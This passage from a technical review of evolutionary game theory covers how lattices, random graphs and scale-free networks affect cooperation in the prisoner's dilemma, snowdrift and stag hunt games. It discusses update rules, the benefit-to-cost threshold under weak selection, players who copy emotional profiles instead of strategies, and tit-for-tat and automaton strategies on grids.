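Hauert had surveyed a much larger part of the payoff plane in 2002, with S and T from −5 to 5 and runs that started with either 20% or 80% cooperators. Roca and colleagues object that his runs were too short and that he compared the grid only with a well-mixed population. His results therefore cannot separate the effect of spatial arrangement from the effect of having few partners.

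Hauert stopped after 24 generations because a strategy needs about 25 to spread across a grid 51 players wide, so the grid's limited size should not yet affect the population. He acknowledged that this tends to overestimate the rarer strategy's share. Roca and colleagues reply that clusters in the stag hunt may need far longer to fill a grid, and that the only way to test for effects of grid size is to use larger grids.

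The two studies' results differ most clearly for the stag hunt when copying involves chance. Hauert reported that the grid helped cooperation when the starting share of cooperators was low and hindered it when the share was high. Roca and colleagues found that the grid helped at starting shares of one third, one half and two thirds. They did not test a starting share of 80%, but Hauert's short runs could have produced the apparent harm, since a population on its way to full cooperation still contains defectors when the run stops.

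Roca and colleagues also misread Hauert when they say that their results refute his claim that the effect of space hardly depends on the update rule. Hauert used "update rule of the lattice" to mean the choice between synchronous and asynchronous updating, and he wrote that chance in the players' own copying rules had a much larger influence. The two studies therefore agree that the timing of updates seldom matters and the copying rule often does. Hauert also limited his claim about the prisoner's dilemma to a small range of payoffs, and he found that cooperators could hardly persist in that game under the Moran-type rule.

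### The benefit-to-cost rule under weak selection

In the simulations above, game payoffs largely determine whose strategy spreads. Many mathematical results instead assume weak selection, in which a player's fitness is 1 − w + w × (its score), with w close to zero. Biologists justify this by noting that a single game is only one of many influences on reproduction. The assumption also makes exact calculation possible.

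In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the game of costly helping under death-birth updating, where neighbours compete to fill a dead player's site. They found that selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours. "Favours" has a precise meaning here. Without selection, the descendants of one cooperator among N players eventually take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if it raises that probability above 1/N. In a population of 100, this means a chance above 1%, so the lone cooperator will still usually fail.

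The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector that compete for an empty site between them. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Players tend to resemble their neighbours because strategies spread locally, and under weak selection the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does. It therefore gains an extra b but loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its average payoff advantage is b − ck, which is positive when b/c > k.

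Under birth-death updating, where reproduction comes first, cooperation loses its advantage. A cooperator and a defector that compete at a border are neighbours. The cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same number of benefits on average, but only the cooperator bears costs, so no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to favour cooperation.

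A third process, imitation, resembles the Moran-type rule but uses fitness instead of score. The player's own fitness also counts, so the requirement rises to b/c > k + 2.

The derivation for general networks uses the pair approximation and assumes that every player has the same number of neighbours and that N is much larger than k. For players arranged in a circle, a direct calculation gives b/c > 2 in large populations. Ohtsuki and colleagues ran simulations with w = 0.01, populations of 100 and 500, and a million runs for each setting. The simulations agreed well with the rule, but cooperators needed a b/c ratio somewhat above k, especially in the smaller population.

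On the payoff plane, games of costly helping satisfy T − 1 = −S = c/(b − c). Substituting b/c > k turns the rule into an upper limit of 1/(k − 1) on both quantities:

| Neighbours k | Limit on T − 1 = −S, death-birth | Limit on T − 1 = −S, imitation | Birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | Never favoured |
| 6 | 1/5 | 1/7 | Never favoured |
| 8 | 1/7 | 1/9 | Never favoured |

With eight neighbours, cooperation is therefore favoured under death-birth updating only if T is below about 1.143 and S is above −0.143.

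These limits do not predict survival under strong selection. On the eight-neighbour grid with proportional imitation, cooperators survived up to T = 1.18, where the benefit is about 6.6 times the cost, so the rule b/c > k is too strict. On the four-neighbour grid under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, they needed a benefit about 48 times the cost, so b/c > k is far too lenient.

### Replacing the grid with a different game

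Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, extended the calculation to any game between two players. Under weak selection, a population on a large random regular graph behaves like a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game. The payoffs R and P stay the same, while S becomes S + Δ and T becomes T − Δ. The correction Δ depends on the updating process:

death-birth: Δ = (k + 1 + S − T)/((k + 1)(k − 2))

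imitation: Δ = (k + 3 + 3S − 3T)/((k + 3)(k − 2))

birth-death: Δ = (1 + S − T)/(k − 2)

The formulas apply only when k is above 2. A positive Δ helps cooperators, and the correction shrinks as players gain more neighbours. The Fermi rule with very large K has the same correction as birth-death updating.

Roca and colleagues print the death-birth and imitation formulas with their names swapped, and so describe imitation as the process most favourable to cooperation. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* confirms the death-birth formula given here. The corrected payoffs also reproduce b/c > k for death-birth updating and b/c > k + 2 for imitation only if the formulas are assigned as they are here.

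With k = 8 and death-birth updating, b = 9 and c = 1 give T = 1.125 and S = −0.125. The correction is (9 − 1.25)/54, or about 0.144. Subtracting it from T and adding it to S gives T = 0.981 and S = 0.019, which define a harmony game, so everyone ends up cooperating. If b is 7 instead, then T = 1.167 and S = −0.167, and the correction of 0.142 is too small to stop the game from being a prisoner's dilemma.

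The correction can also produce a stable mix of cooperators and defectors. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = 0, the correction is 0.139, which turns the game into a snowdrift game with 0.139/0.5, or about 28%, cooperators at equilibrium. Across the whole prisoner's dilemma square at k = 8, the correction turns about 2% of games into harmony games, 12% into snowdrift games and 12% into stag hunts. The other 75% stay prisoner's dilemmas and end in full defection.

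For the snowdrift game with shared shovelling, Ohtsuki and Nowak found that death-birth and imitation updating always raise cooperation, while birth-death updating raises it only when T is below 1.5, whatever the number of neighbours. They compare this result with the reduced cooperation that Hauert and Doebeli had found on lattices, since a rule in that study resembles the Fermi rule. The two results agree only in direction, because Hauert and Doebeli used strong selection.

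The corrections depend on S and T only through their difference. A snowdrift game and a stag hunt with the same T − S therefore receive the same correction, so the network either helps cooperation in both or hinders it in both. Under strong selection, lattices often help cooperation in one game and harm it in the other. Roca and colleagues observed the change between these two patterns in simulations with the Fermi rule on an eight-neighbour grid. At K = 0.1, the results were close to those for proportional imitation. As K rose to 1 and then 10, the effects became weaker and more alike in the two games.

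Roca and colleagues conclude from such simulations that weak selection largely suppresses the influence of networks. But they tested this only with the Fermi rule, which gives cooperators no advantage in games of costly helping when selection is weak. Death-birth updating does give them an advantage, so the choice of update rule still matters even then.

### One number for each network

Under weak selection, a single condition can summarise what a network does in all four games. Cooperation is favoured over defection, meaning that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector, when

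T − S < σ

The number σ depends on the network and the updating process but not on the payoffs. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and the condition is the same as risk dominance in the stag hunt. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, derive a condition for death-birth updating that gives σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

With eight neighbours, σ is 9/7, or about 1.29. Cooperation is then favoured over defection in about three quarters of the stag-hunt square, compared with half in a well-mixed population. Under birth-death updating, σ stays at 1. A network can therefore help players reach the payoff-dominant outcome of a stag hunt even when defection is less risky, but only under some update rules.

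These formulas come from the pair approximation, but mathematicians have since proved some of them. *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) uses earlier theorems by Cox, Durrett and Perkins to study infinite lattices with at least three dimensions. If the payoffs have only a small effect and the lattice is viewed at a large enough scale, the share of cooperators follows an equation that combines the diffusion of strategies through space with the replicator equation for a corrected game. For a cubic lattice with six neighbours per player, death-birth updating gives σ = 7/5, the same value as the approximate formula.

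The proof does not cover flat grids. It traces strategies back through random walks, and two such walks always meet eventually on an infinite flat grid but may never meet in three dimensions.

### A formula for any network

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact condition for cooperation to be favoured on finite networks of any shape, including those with links of different strengths. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the path back through these earlier players is a random walk. Two players whose walks meet got their strategy from the same source, so players whose walks meet quickly tend to have the same strategy.

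Let t_n be the average meeting time for two walks that start n random steps apart. Under death-birth updating, cooperation is favoured if b/c exceeds

t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

provided that t₃ is larger than t₁. The indices reflect who helps whom. A cooperator's helpers are one step away. Its competitors for an empty site are two steps away, and their helpers are three steps from the original cooperator. Cooperation can spread if a cooperator's neighbours resemble it more than its competitors' neighbours do, by enough to cover the cost.

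For a grid with joined edges, the meeting times are t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k. The threshold is then

(N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

On an eight-neighbour grid, b/c must exceed 9.33 for selection to favour cooperation among 100 players, and 8.01 among 10,000, which explains why small simulated populations needed more than b/c = k. Selection never favours cooperation if each player neighbours half the population or more.

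The formula contains only N and k, so triangles make no difference on such a grid. Under strong selection, by contrast, Roca and colleagues found that triangles were the main reason lattices differed from random graphs. Triangles help a cluster grow when players respond strongly to scores. Under weak selection, copying is mostly random and determines who neighbours whom. The outcome then depends on how often a player's partner chooses that player in return, and on an unweighted grid this probability is always 1/k.

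Stronger ties between particular pairs raise this probability. If everyone in a large population has eight neighbours, and one of each player's eight links is ten times as strong as each of the others, the threshold falls from 8 to 17²/(10² + 7), or about 2.7. Allen and colleagues conclude that cooperation does best in societies built on strong pairwise ties. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) express the same idea as an "effective degree", which replaces the count of neighbours when every player's links have the same total strength.

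Small changes to a network can also have large effects. On a star, one hub is linked to many outer players, who have no other neighbours. The outer players compete for the hub's site whenever it becomes empty, and all receive the same help from the hub. A cooperating outer player therefore pays a cost without gaining an advantage over its competitors, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. If the hubs of two large stars are linked, cooperation is favoured when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 5/2.

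Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. In 29% of them, no benefit-to-cost ratio could favour cooperation. In the rest, the threshold was always higher than the average number of neighbours. Networks with the same average could still have very different thresholds, and even knowing how many neighbours each player had was not enough to determine the threshold. Specially built networks can have lower thresholds than random ones. When many stars share a fully connected set of hubs, the threshold approaches 3/2, which is below the average of two neighbours per player.

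The formula is exact only for weak selection, but simulations on four networks matched it closely when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%. For selection of any strength, no efficient general method can exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the weak-selection approach to games that change over time, and *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) extends it to players who compare themselves with others.

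### How hubs help cooperators

Many social networks have a few members with far more links than the rest. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco studied games on scale-free networks, an extreme version of this pattern. These networks are usually built by adding players one at a time, with each new player preferring to link to those who already have many neighbours. According to *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos and Pacheco found that scale-free networks significantly increase the survival of cooperation under strong selection.

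Roca and colleagues describe how the network's effect on cooperation depends on the game. They compare three kinds of network with an average of eight neighbours per player: random regular graphs, ordinary random graphs in which the number of neighbours varies moderately, and scale-free networks. Under proportional imitation, cooperation rises clearly from each kind to the next in the snowdrift game, and rises less in the stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma. Under copy-the-best, unequal numbers of neighbours reduce cooperation in the stag hunt, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma peaks on ordinary random graphs.

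Hubs help cooperation because each player's score is the sum of its payoffs against all its neighbours. Suppose a hub with 50 neighbours plays the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. If it cooperates while all its neighbours defect, it scores 25. A defector with eight neighbours can score at most 12, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy the hub, whose score rises to 50 once they all cooperate.

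A defecting hub with 25 cooperating neighbours scores 37.5, so they tend to copy it and defect. Its score then falls towards zero, and it may copy a cooperator. Hubs therefore tend to become and remain cooperators, and their many neighbours copy them.

This works best when S is above 0, because a cooperating hub then earns something from every neighbour. In a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.5, the same hub's many links initially make its position worse, because it scores −25 if all its neighbours defect and needs at least 17 cooperating neighbours to score above zero.

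The advantage also depends on how the model counts payoffs. If each player's score is its average payoff per game, a cooperating hub surrounded by defectors scores 0.5, the same as any other cooperator in that position. Averaging therefore removes the extra payoff from additional links that makes hubs influential. Allen and colleagues found that some uneven networks still favour cooperation when payoffs are averaged, but none of the random networks they tested had a threshold below its average number of neighbours.

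Deducting points for links has a similar effect. If each player loses 1 point per link per round, all four payoffs fall by 1. On a regular network, everyone's score falls by the same amount, so proportional imitation and copy-the-best produce the same outcome as before. But the cooperating hub with 50 defecting neighbours now scores −25 instead of 25, while a defector with eight defecting neighbours scores −8, so the hub is likely to copy the defector.

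Setting P = 0 therefore matters on a network with hubs, because it assumes that maintaining a link between two defectors subtracts nothing from their payoffs. Roca and colleagues note that adding a constant to every payoff favours players with many neighbours, and subtracting one penalises them. Anyone who claims that hubs promote cooperation needs to specify how much each link subtracts from a player's payoff and whether players respond to total or average payoffs.

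## Copying emotional profiles instead of strategies

In most of the models so far, each player makes the same move against all its neighbours and copies a neighbour by adopting that neighbour's move. In the snowdrift game, such copying breaks up checkerboards and other patterns in which neighbours take different roles. In *Imitating emotions instead of strategies in spatial games elevates social welfare* (Szolnoki, Xie, Wang and Perc, 2011), players instead copy a neighbour's emotional profile, which is a rule for treating richer and poorer neighbours.

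Two earlier models of the prisoner's dilemma included parts of this idea. In *Adoption of simultaneous different strategies against different opponents enhances cooperation* (2009), players on a square lattice or a ring could use a different strategy against each opponent, and replaced whichever strategy earned them least. Some cooperation survived even when the temptation to defect was very large. In Brede's *Playing against the fittest* (2011), players chose more successful neighbours as partners more often, which also widened the range of payoffs where cooperation survives. With emotional profiles, a player can act differently towards each neighbour, depending on which of the two earns more.

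### Two numbers for each player

A profile consists of two probabilities. Alpha (α) is the chance that a player cooperates with a neighbour who earns no more than it does, and beta (β) is the chance that it cooperates with one who earns more. In this model, always cooperating with poorer neighbours (α = 1) is called goodwill or sympathy, and never cooperating with richer ones (β = 0) is called envy. The ordinary strategies are special cases, since a player with (α, β) = (1, 1) always cooperates and one with (0, 0) always defects.

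Szolnoki, Xie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of emotions on networks leads to the evolution of cooperation*, set out the procedure in a follow-up on other networks. With four neighbours per player, it works as follows:

1. Every player starts with a random profile and a random score between 4S and 4T.
2. A randomly chosen player plays all its neighbours and receives a new score. On each link, the two players' current scores determine whether each of them uses its α or its β.
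3. One random neighbour of that player also plays all its own neighbours.
4. This neighbour may then copy the first player under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. It decides separately about α and about β.
5. It recalculates its score with its new profile.

If the first player leads by one point, the neighbour copies each number with a probability of 0.88, so it copies both 78% of the time and exactly one 21% of the time. Copying the numbers separately prevents an unusually successful pair from spreading as a unit. The 2013 simulations started with 100 possible values of each number, or 10,000 profiles, and no new values could appear later. In almost every simulation, a single profile eventually took over the whole population.

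The level of cooperation is now the share of moves that are cooperative, because one player can cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others. Once everyone has the same profile, the richer player on each link cooperates with probability α and the poorer one with probability β, so the level of cooperation is (α + β)/2, ignoring ties.

### One link through a payoff update

Suppose everyone has α = 1 and β = 0 in the snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5. Player A scores 5, its neighbour B scores 3, and A's other three neighbours score 3, 4 and 4.

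When A plays B, A cooperates because B is poorer, and B defects because A is richer. A receives 0.5 and B receives 1.5. The same happens on A's other three links, so A's new score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which makes A poorer than B. The next time they play, B cooperates and A defects. If the neighbours' scores have not changed, A receives 1.5 from each of them and its score rises to 6.

A player with h richer neighbours scores hT + (4 − h)S under this profile. Since T is larger than S, a poor player tends to do well at its next update and a rich one badly, so players keep switching roles. Copying no longer disturbs this division of roles. If A copies B's profile, A's profile stays the same, and the two still choose opposite moves based on their scores.

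With this profile, the 2011 paper reports a cooperation level of 0.5 and a checkerboard arrangement. In a perfect checkerboard, the cooperators on the white squares are the richer players. Under best response, they would cooperate for ever. Under this profile, if all players recalculated their scores at once, the white players would drop to 4S, the black players would rise to 4T, and the two groups would swap roles. The swapping is less regular when players recalculate one at a time.

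The cooperation level depends on how the model treats ties in payoff. In the 2011 version, a player treats an equally rich neighbour like a poorer one, so two tied players with α = 1 both cooperate. The 2013 version uses the average of α and β for ties. A cooperation level of 0.5 under the 2011 rule implies that few neighbours were tied.

### Which profile takes over in each game

| Game | Copying strategies on a four-neighbour grid | Profile that takes over, as (α, β) | Share of cooperative moves |
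|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game | All cooperate | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | A mixture that depends on T and S, with cooperators dying out in part of the square | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Stag hunt | All cooperate or all defect | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 1 or 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | All defect, except close to T = 1 and S = 0 | (1, 0) if S is only slightly negative, otherwise (0, 0) | 0.5 or 0 |

Much of this diagram follows from the payoffs available to a single player when everyone else has the profile (1, 0). A richer neighbour cooperates with this player, who earns T by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so envy gives the higher payoff when T is above 1. A poorer neighbour defects, so the player earns S by cooperating and 0 by defecting, and goodwill gives the higher payoff when S is above 0.

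Both conditions hold in the snowdrift game, so neither player on a link would gain by changing its move. In the harmony game, T is below 1, so cooperating with richer neighbours also gives a higher payoff, and everyone ends up cooperating. In the stag hunt, both parts of the profile (1, 0) do worse than their opposites. The population ends in full cooperation or full defection, practically the same result as when players copy strategies.

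The same calculation predicts (0, 0) throughout the prisoner's dilemma, but goodwill towards poorer neighbours prevails when S is only slightly negative. This is the largest difference from copying strategies.

One reason is that β = 0 limits what defectors can gain. Suppose T = 1.5 and S = −0.1, and a player with the profile (0, 0) has only (1, 0) neighbours. While it is poorer than all of them, it scores 4 × 1.5 = 6, exactly as a (1, 0) player would. Once it is richer, they all defect against it and it scores 0. A (1, 0) player in that position would score −0.4, so the defector's only advantage is 0.4 points when it is richer than its neighbours. Neighbours that copy the defector earn nothing from playing each other, whereas two (1, 0) neighbours earn 1.4 between them in every game.

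Szolnoki, Xie, Wang and Perc also found that a higher temptation T can widen the region of goodwill in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, a higher T only rewards defectors. When everyone has the profile (1, 0), the poorer of two neighbours receives T and the richer one, who helps it, receives S. Raising T therefore increases their combined payoff without reducing what the richer player receives.

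### When dividing the roles beats full cooperation

The 2011 paper presents the outcome as socially optimal. Two neighbours earn a total of S + T if exactly one cooperates, 2 if both do and 0 if neither does, so dividing the roles is better than full cooperation only where S + T exceeds 2. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) requires 2R to be larger than T + S in its definition of a social dilemma, which excludes the games where divided roles are best.

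On the payoff plane, S + T exceeds 2 in half of the snowdrift square and nowhere else. The table gives average payoffs per game for four examples:

| Payoffs | Everyone cooperates | Roles divided on every link | Well-mixed population in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift, T = 1.8, S = 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Snowdrift, T = 1.5, S = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Snowdrift, T = 1.1, S = 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
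| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 1.5, S = −0.1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

The claim of a social optimum is correct for the first example, where no set of moves could give the population a higher total payoff. It is also correct for the second, a shovelling game with T + S = 2, although full cooperation would give the same total.

With T = 1.1 and S = 0.5, the profile (1, 0) gives a lower average payoff than either full cooperation or the mixed equilibrium, in which 83% of a well-mixed population cooperates. This happens in about a seventh of the snowdrift square, next to the line T = 1, because the profile's fixed cooperation level of 0.5 is too low when the temptation to defect is small.

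In the prisoner's dilemma, S + T is always below 2, so divided roles can never be optimal, but they are still much better than full defection wherever S + T is positive. On a grid, players keep switching roles, so no player is permanently left with the cooperator's lower payoff, unlike on the best-response checkerboard.

A higher total payoff does not require more cooperation. In the snowdrift game with T = 1.2, players earn an average of 1 per game when one player in each pair cooperates and the other defects, although only half of all moves are then cooperative. In a well-mixed population with 80% cooperators, the average is 0.96.

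### Emotions, information and reciprocity

Players who copy emotional profiles need more information than those who copy strategies. Before each game, they must know whether the neighbour's score is higher than their own. To copy a profile, they must also know the neighbour's α and β. A player can see a neighbour's move, but can infer the neighbour's probability of cooperating with richer players only from many games with different partners. The model assumes that players can observe α and β directly.

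Szolnoki and colleagues use "emotion" to mean the freedom to treat partners differently according to their success, and they write that such a simple model cannot account for actual human behaviour. They describe β = 1 both as a lack of envy and as servility, which are different motives for the same behaviour. When T is above 1, a purely selfish player would also choose β = 0 against a richer neighbour who is going to cooperate, so the spread of β = 0 is not evidence that envy evolves.

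A player with an emotional profile responds only to the partner's score, unlike a player using a reciprocal strategy such as tit for tat, who responds to the partner's earlier moves. A player with α = 1 keeps cooperating with a poorer neighbour even if that neighbour defects every time. Szolnoki and colleagues stress that cooperation in their model survives without reciprocity, and that the population can remain stable while one player on a link cooperates and the other defects.

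Other models use emotional terms for rules that are closer to reciprocity. In *Developing Co-operation Through Simulated Emotional Behaviour*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave 338 agents thresholds for anger and gratitude. Depending on its thresholds, an agent stopped cooperating after one, two or three defections by a partner and resumed after one, two or three cooperative moves. Every five rounds, agents compared scores with their neighbours and could copy the thresholds of a neighbour they admired for its success.

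In 12 of the 14 scenarios, agents that were slowest to anger and quickest to forgive became the most common type in the arrangement of neighbours with the highest total score. The other two scenarios started with 70% or 90% cooperators. The agents used payoffs only to decide whom to copy, not to choose their moves. *Emotional Strategies as Catalysts for Cooperation in Signed Networks* (Righi and Takács, 2014) defines the "emotional" strategy as cooperating with partners one likes and defecting against those one dislikes, regardless of payoffs.

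### Networks with unequal numbers of neighbours

The 2013 follow-up first replaced the grid with a random regular graph on which every player has four neighbours, and the final profiles were almost the same. Szolnoki and colleagues conclude that compact clusters of cooperators are irrelevant when players copy profiles. The comparison is a weak test of this, because these two networks often give similar results even when players copy strategies. A lattice with triangles would be a better test.

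Unequal numbers of neighbours had a much larger effect. Szolnoki and colleagues used four kinds of random graph, starting with one on which players had three, four or five neighbours and then increasing the spread. As the spread grew, the winning profile in the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma gradually changed from high α and low β to low α and high β. The change went further on scale-free networks, where players ended up cooperating with richer neighbours and mostly defecting on poorer ones. Results in the harmony game and the stag hunt changed little.

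The order in which profiles disappeared helps explain this result. In a scale-free population of 5,000 with T = 1.5 and S = −0.1, players who cooperated with almost everyone died out first, followed by the remaining profiles with moderate or high α, and finally those with low β.

A hub's score depends heavily on how it treats poorer neighbours, since nearly all its neighbours are poorer. Suppose a hub has 50 poorer neighbours at these payoffs. If everyone has the profile (1, 0), the hub cooperates while its neighbours defect, and it scores −5. If everyone has (0, 1), the hub defects while its neighbours cooperate, and it scores 75. It also stays richer than they are, so the roles stay the same and the hub remains a model for others to copy.

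When Szolnoki and colleagues removed the hubs' advantage by dividing each player's score by its number of neighbours, the profiles from regular networks returned.

At T = 1.5 and S = −0.1, the scale-free network reached a cooperation level of about 0.6. Players with few links almost always cooperated, and the largest hubs hardly ever did. Szolnoki and colleagues then imposed high α and low β on the same kind of network, and cooperation reached only 0.30 to 0.35 in the most difficult snowdrift and prisoner's dilemma games. They argue that the network "selects" the profile that produces the highest attainable cooperation.

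These cooperation levels probably depend on whether one averages over players or over moves. For example, if a hub has 50 neighbours with no other links, and T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, then the hub defects and its neighbours cooperate under (0, 1), and the reverse happens under (1, 0). Cooperation averaged over players is 98% in the first case and 2% in the second. Cooperation averaged over moves is 50% in both cases, and the total payoff is the same.

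The imposed profile should likewise have produced close to half cooperative moves if its α was near 1 and its β near 0. The reported 0.30 to 0.35 therefore seems to be an average over players, unless the imposed values were much less extreme. If it is an average, the higher cooperation level on scale-free networks reflects which players cooperate, and total payoff may be little or no higher.

The distribution of payoffs is also far less equal than on the grid. At S = −0.1, a player with the profile (0, 1) whose neighbours are all richer loses 0.1 in every game, so it would do better if everyone defected. Szolnoki and colleagues call this outcome a "dictators' dream" and concede that the majority may not be happy with it.

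### Variants from 2018 to 2026

Later models changed the players' options, the way they value payoffs or the game itself. *The role of emotions in spatial prisoner’s dilemma game with voluntary participation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2018) kept the copying of profiles on a square lattice but let players decline to take part. As T rose from 1 to 2, the outcome went from orderly to chaotic and back to orderly, and the results split near T = 1.2. Players respected the successful and sympathised with the weak at low T, but at high T they would "bully the weak and fear the strong". If fear means cooperating with richer neighbours, this is the low-α, high-β profile that the 2013 study found only on networks where players have different numbers of neighbours. Letting players stay out may therefore produce the same hierarchy on a grid where everyone has the same number.

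In *Emotion-driven switching game environments facilitates general cooperation*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) let emotions determine the stakes as well as the moves. Players tended to enter a high-value game with partners they recognised and a low-value game with less reliable ones. Cooperation could then spread even when neither game supported it alone. Cooperative moves, positive emotions and high-value games reinforced one another, but only after emotional recognition passed a threshold. That threshold was lower on regular networks than on random or scale-free ones, because kind and open-minded players could cluster more easily. Clusters and regular networks did not matter in this way in the 2013 model.

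In another group of models, players copy strategies rather than emotional profiles, but emotions change how they value their payoffs. In *Inequality-induced emotions might promote cooperation in evolutionary games* (2023), players who earn less than others feel envy and those who earn more feel guilt, and both feelings alter the values players compare when deciding whom to copy. Envy reduced cooperation by weakening cooperators, and guilt increased it by weakening defectors.

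*The role of the degree of emotion expression in cooperative evolution* (2025) adds a parameter for how fully players express guilt and envy in a prisoner's dilemma. Fuller expression strengthened the benefit of guilt and reduced the harm from envy. When the degree of expression could evolve, it approached its maximum. "Envy" has a different meaning here than in the 2011 study, where it referred to β = 0 and was part of the profile that sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

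Treating partners differently may help cooperation even without a fixed network. Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel published mathematical models and simulations of such partner-specific responses in 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, a press release on their work, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not require close kinship, reputation or a rigid social structure. In the release's example of two populations over 2,000 generations, one switched abruptly to almost complete cooperation and stayed there despite new selfish mutants, while the other collapsed into defection.

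## Conditional strategies, aspirations and learning

On a grid, strategies that respond to a neighbour's past moves, such as tit for tat, can protect cooperation in games where players who always cooperate would die out. Other models keep the two plain strategies, cooperate and defect, but change how players choose between them, for example by giving each player a target score or letting players learn from their own rewards.

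### Tit for tat against constant defection

Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, let tit for tat compete with constant defection in the textbook prisoner's dilemma, where T = 2 and S = −0.5. After each round, two neighbours play again with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or five when w = 0.8. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 5 points each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector earns 2 in the first round, the tit-for-tat player loses 0.5, and neither gains or loses anything afterwards.

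Dividing these totals by five gives T = 0.4 and S = −0.1, so the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt. Repetition multiplies T and S by 1 − w, so this prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when w is above 0.5. In a well-mixed population at w = 0.8, tit for tat takes over if it starts above 14% of the population, but it cannot spread from a few players.

In the spatial model, a low score raises a player's risk of dying, and a copy of a random neighbour fills the empty site. On a closed line of 500 players, tit for tat took over from every starting share tested (10% to 90%) when w was above 0.6, and always lost when w was below 0.6. The last player in a run of tit-for-tat players has one neighbour of each kind and scores 1/(1 − w) − 0.5, while the defector facing it scores 2. These scores are equal at w = 0.6, which is also where tit for tat becomes risk-dominant. The line therefore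 helps tit for tat when it is rare, but hurts it when it is common and w is between 0.5 and 0.6.

On an eight-neighbour grid of 100 by 100 players, rare tit for tat could invade when w was above about 0.7. At w = 0.6, it won all 50 runs when it started at 70% or 90% of the population, and lost when it started at 50% or less. Nakamaru and colleagues point out that the starting share should stop mattering on an infinite grid, because some areas will always be full of tit for tat and others full of defectors. The outcome then depends only on which way the borders between them move.

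Spite is also advantageous in their model. A player can spread only when a neighbour dies, so lowering a neighbour's score gives it a chance to spread. To separate this effect from clustering, they considered a line on which players change places at random after every replacement. Clusters cannot form there, but spite is still advantageous, and tit for tat can resist rare defectors only when w is above 0.78, compared with 0.5 in an ordinary well-mixed population. Bacteria that poison their competitors are a biological example of spite.

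### Treating each neighbour differently

Kirchkamp (1995), in *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, allowed many more conditional strategies and made the timing random. Each player uses an automaton, a rule with one or two internal states. The state determines the player's move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit for tat is one of the 26 possible automata. A player uses the same automaton against all its neighbours but keeps a separate state for each, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another.

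On an 80 by 80 grid, each pair of neighbours played with probability one half in each period. Players kept an automaton for 20 to 28 periods before choosing again, usually by adopting the one with the highest average payoff nearby. When a player changed its automaton, its neighbours still remembered earlier play.

Kirchkamp first allowed only players who always cooperate or always defect. When players judged their neighbours by the latest payoffs, updating at random times eliminated cooperation in most of the games where cooperation had survived synchronous updating. This extends Huberman and Glance's result to many payoffs and starting patterns. But when players used a neighbour's average payoff over the whole time the neighbour had kept its strategy, random timing had almost no effect.

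Two-state automata supported cooperation in many more games. When everyone played in every period but chose new automata at different times, nearly all moves were cooperative for T below 1.5, and S had little influence. The cooperative region grew further when the games themselves took place at random times.

A straight border on an eight-neighbour grid shows why S matters so little. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, a border player who always cooperates scores 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and the defector facing it scores 4.5. If the cooperators use tit for tat instead, the first-round scores are unchanged, but from the second round on the tit-for-tat player scores 5 per round and the defector 0.

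Memory can also prevent mutual cooperation when a defector adopts tit for tat. The new tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating, but its tit-for-tat neighbours defect in response to its last defection. In the next game they cooperate and it defects, and the two sides keep alternating. Each earns an average of (T + S)/2 per game, or 0.5 in this example, which is less than under mutual cooperation but more than under mutual defection.

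Kirchkamp found that perfectly regular timing of play favoured an automaton that alternates between cooperating and defecting whatever its partner does. Neighbouring copies stayed in step, so they all exploited outsiders in the same periods, and other players copied them when their scores were high. Random timing broke up this coordination, and the automaton then survived mainly in games where T + S exceeds 2, meaning that taking turns yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

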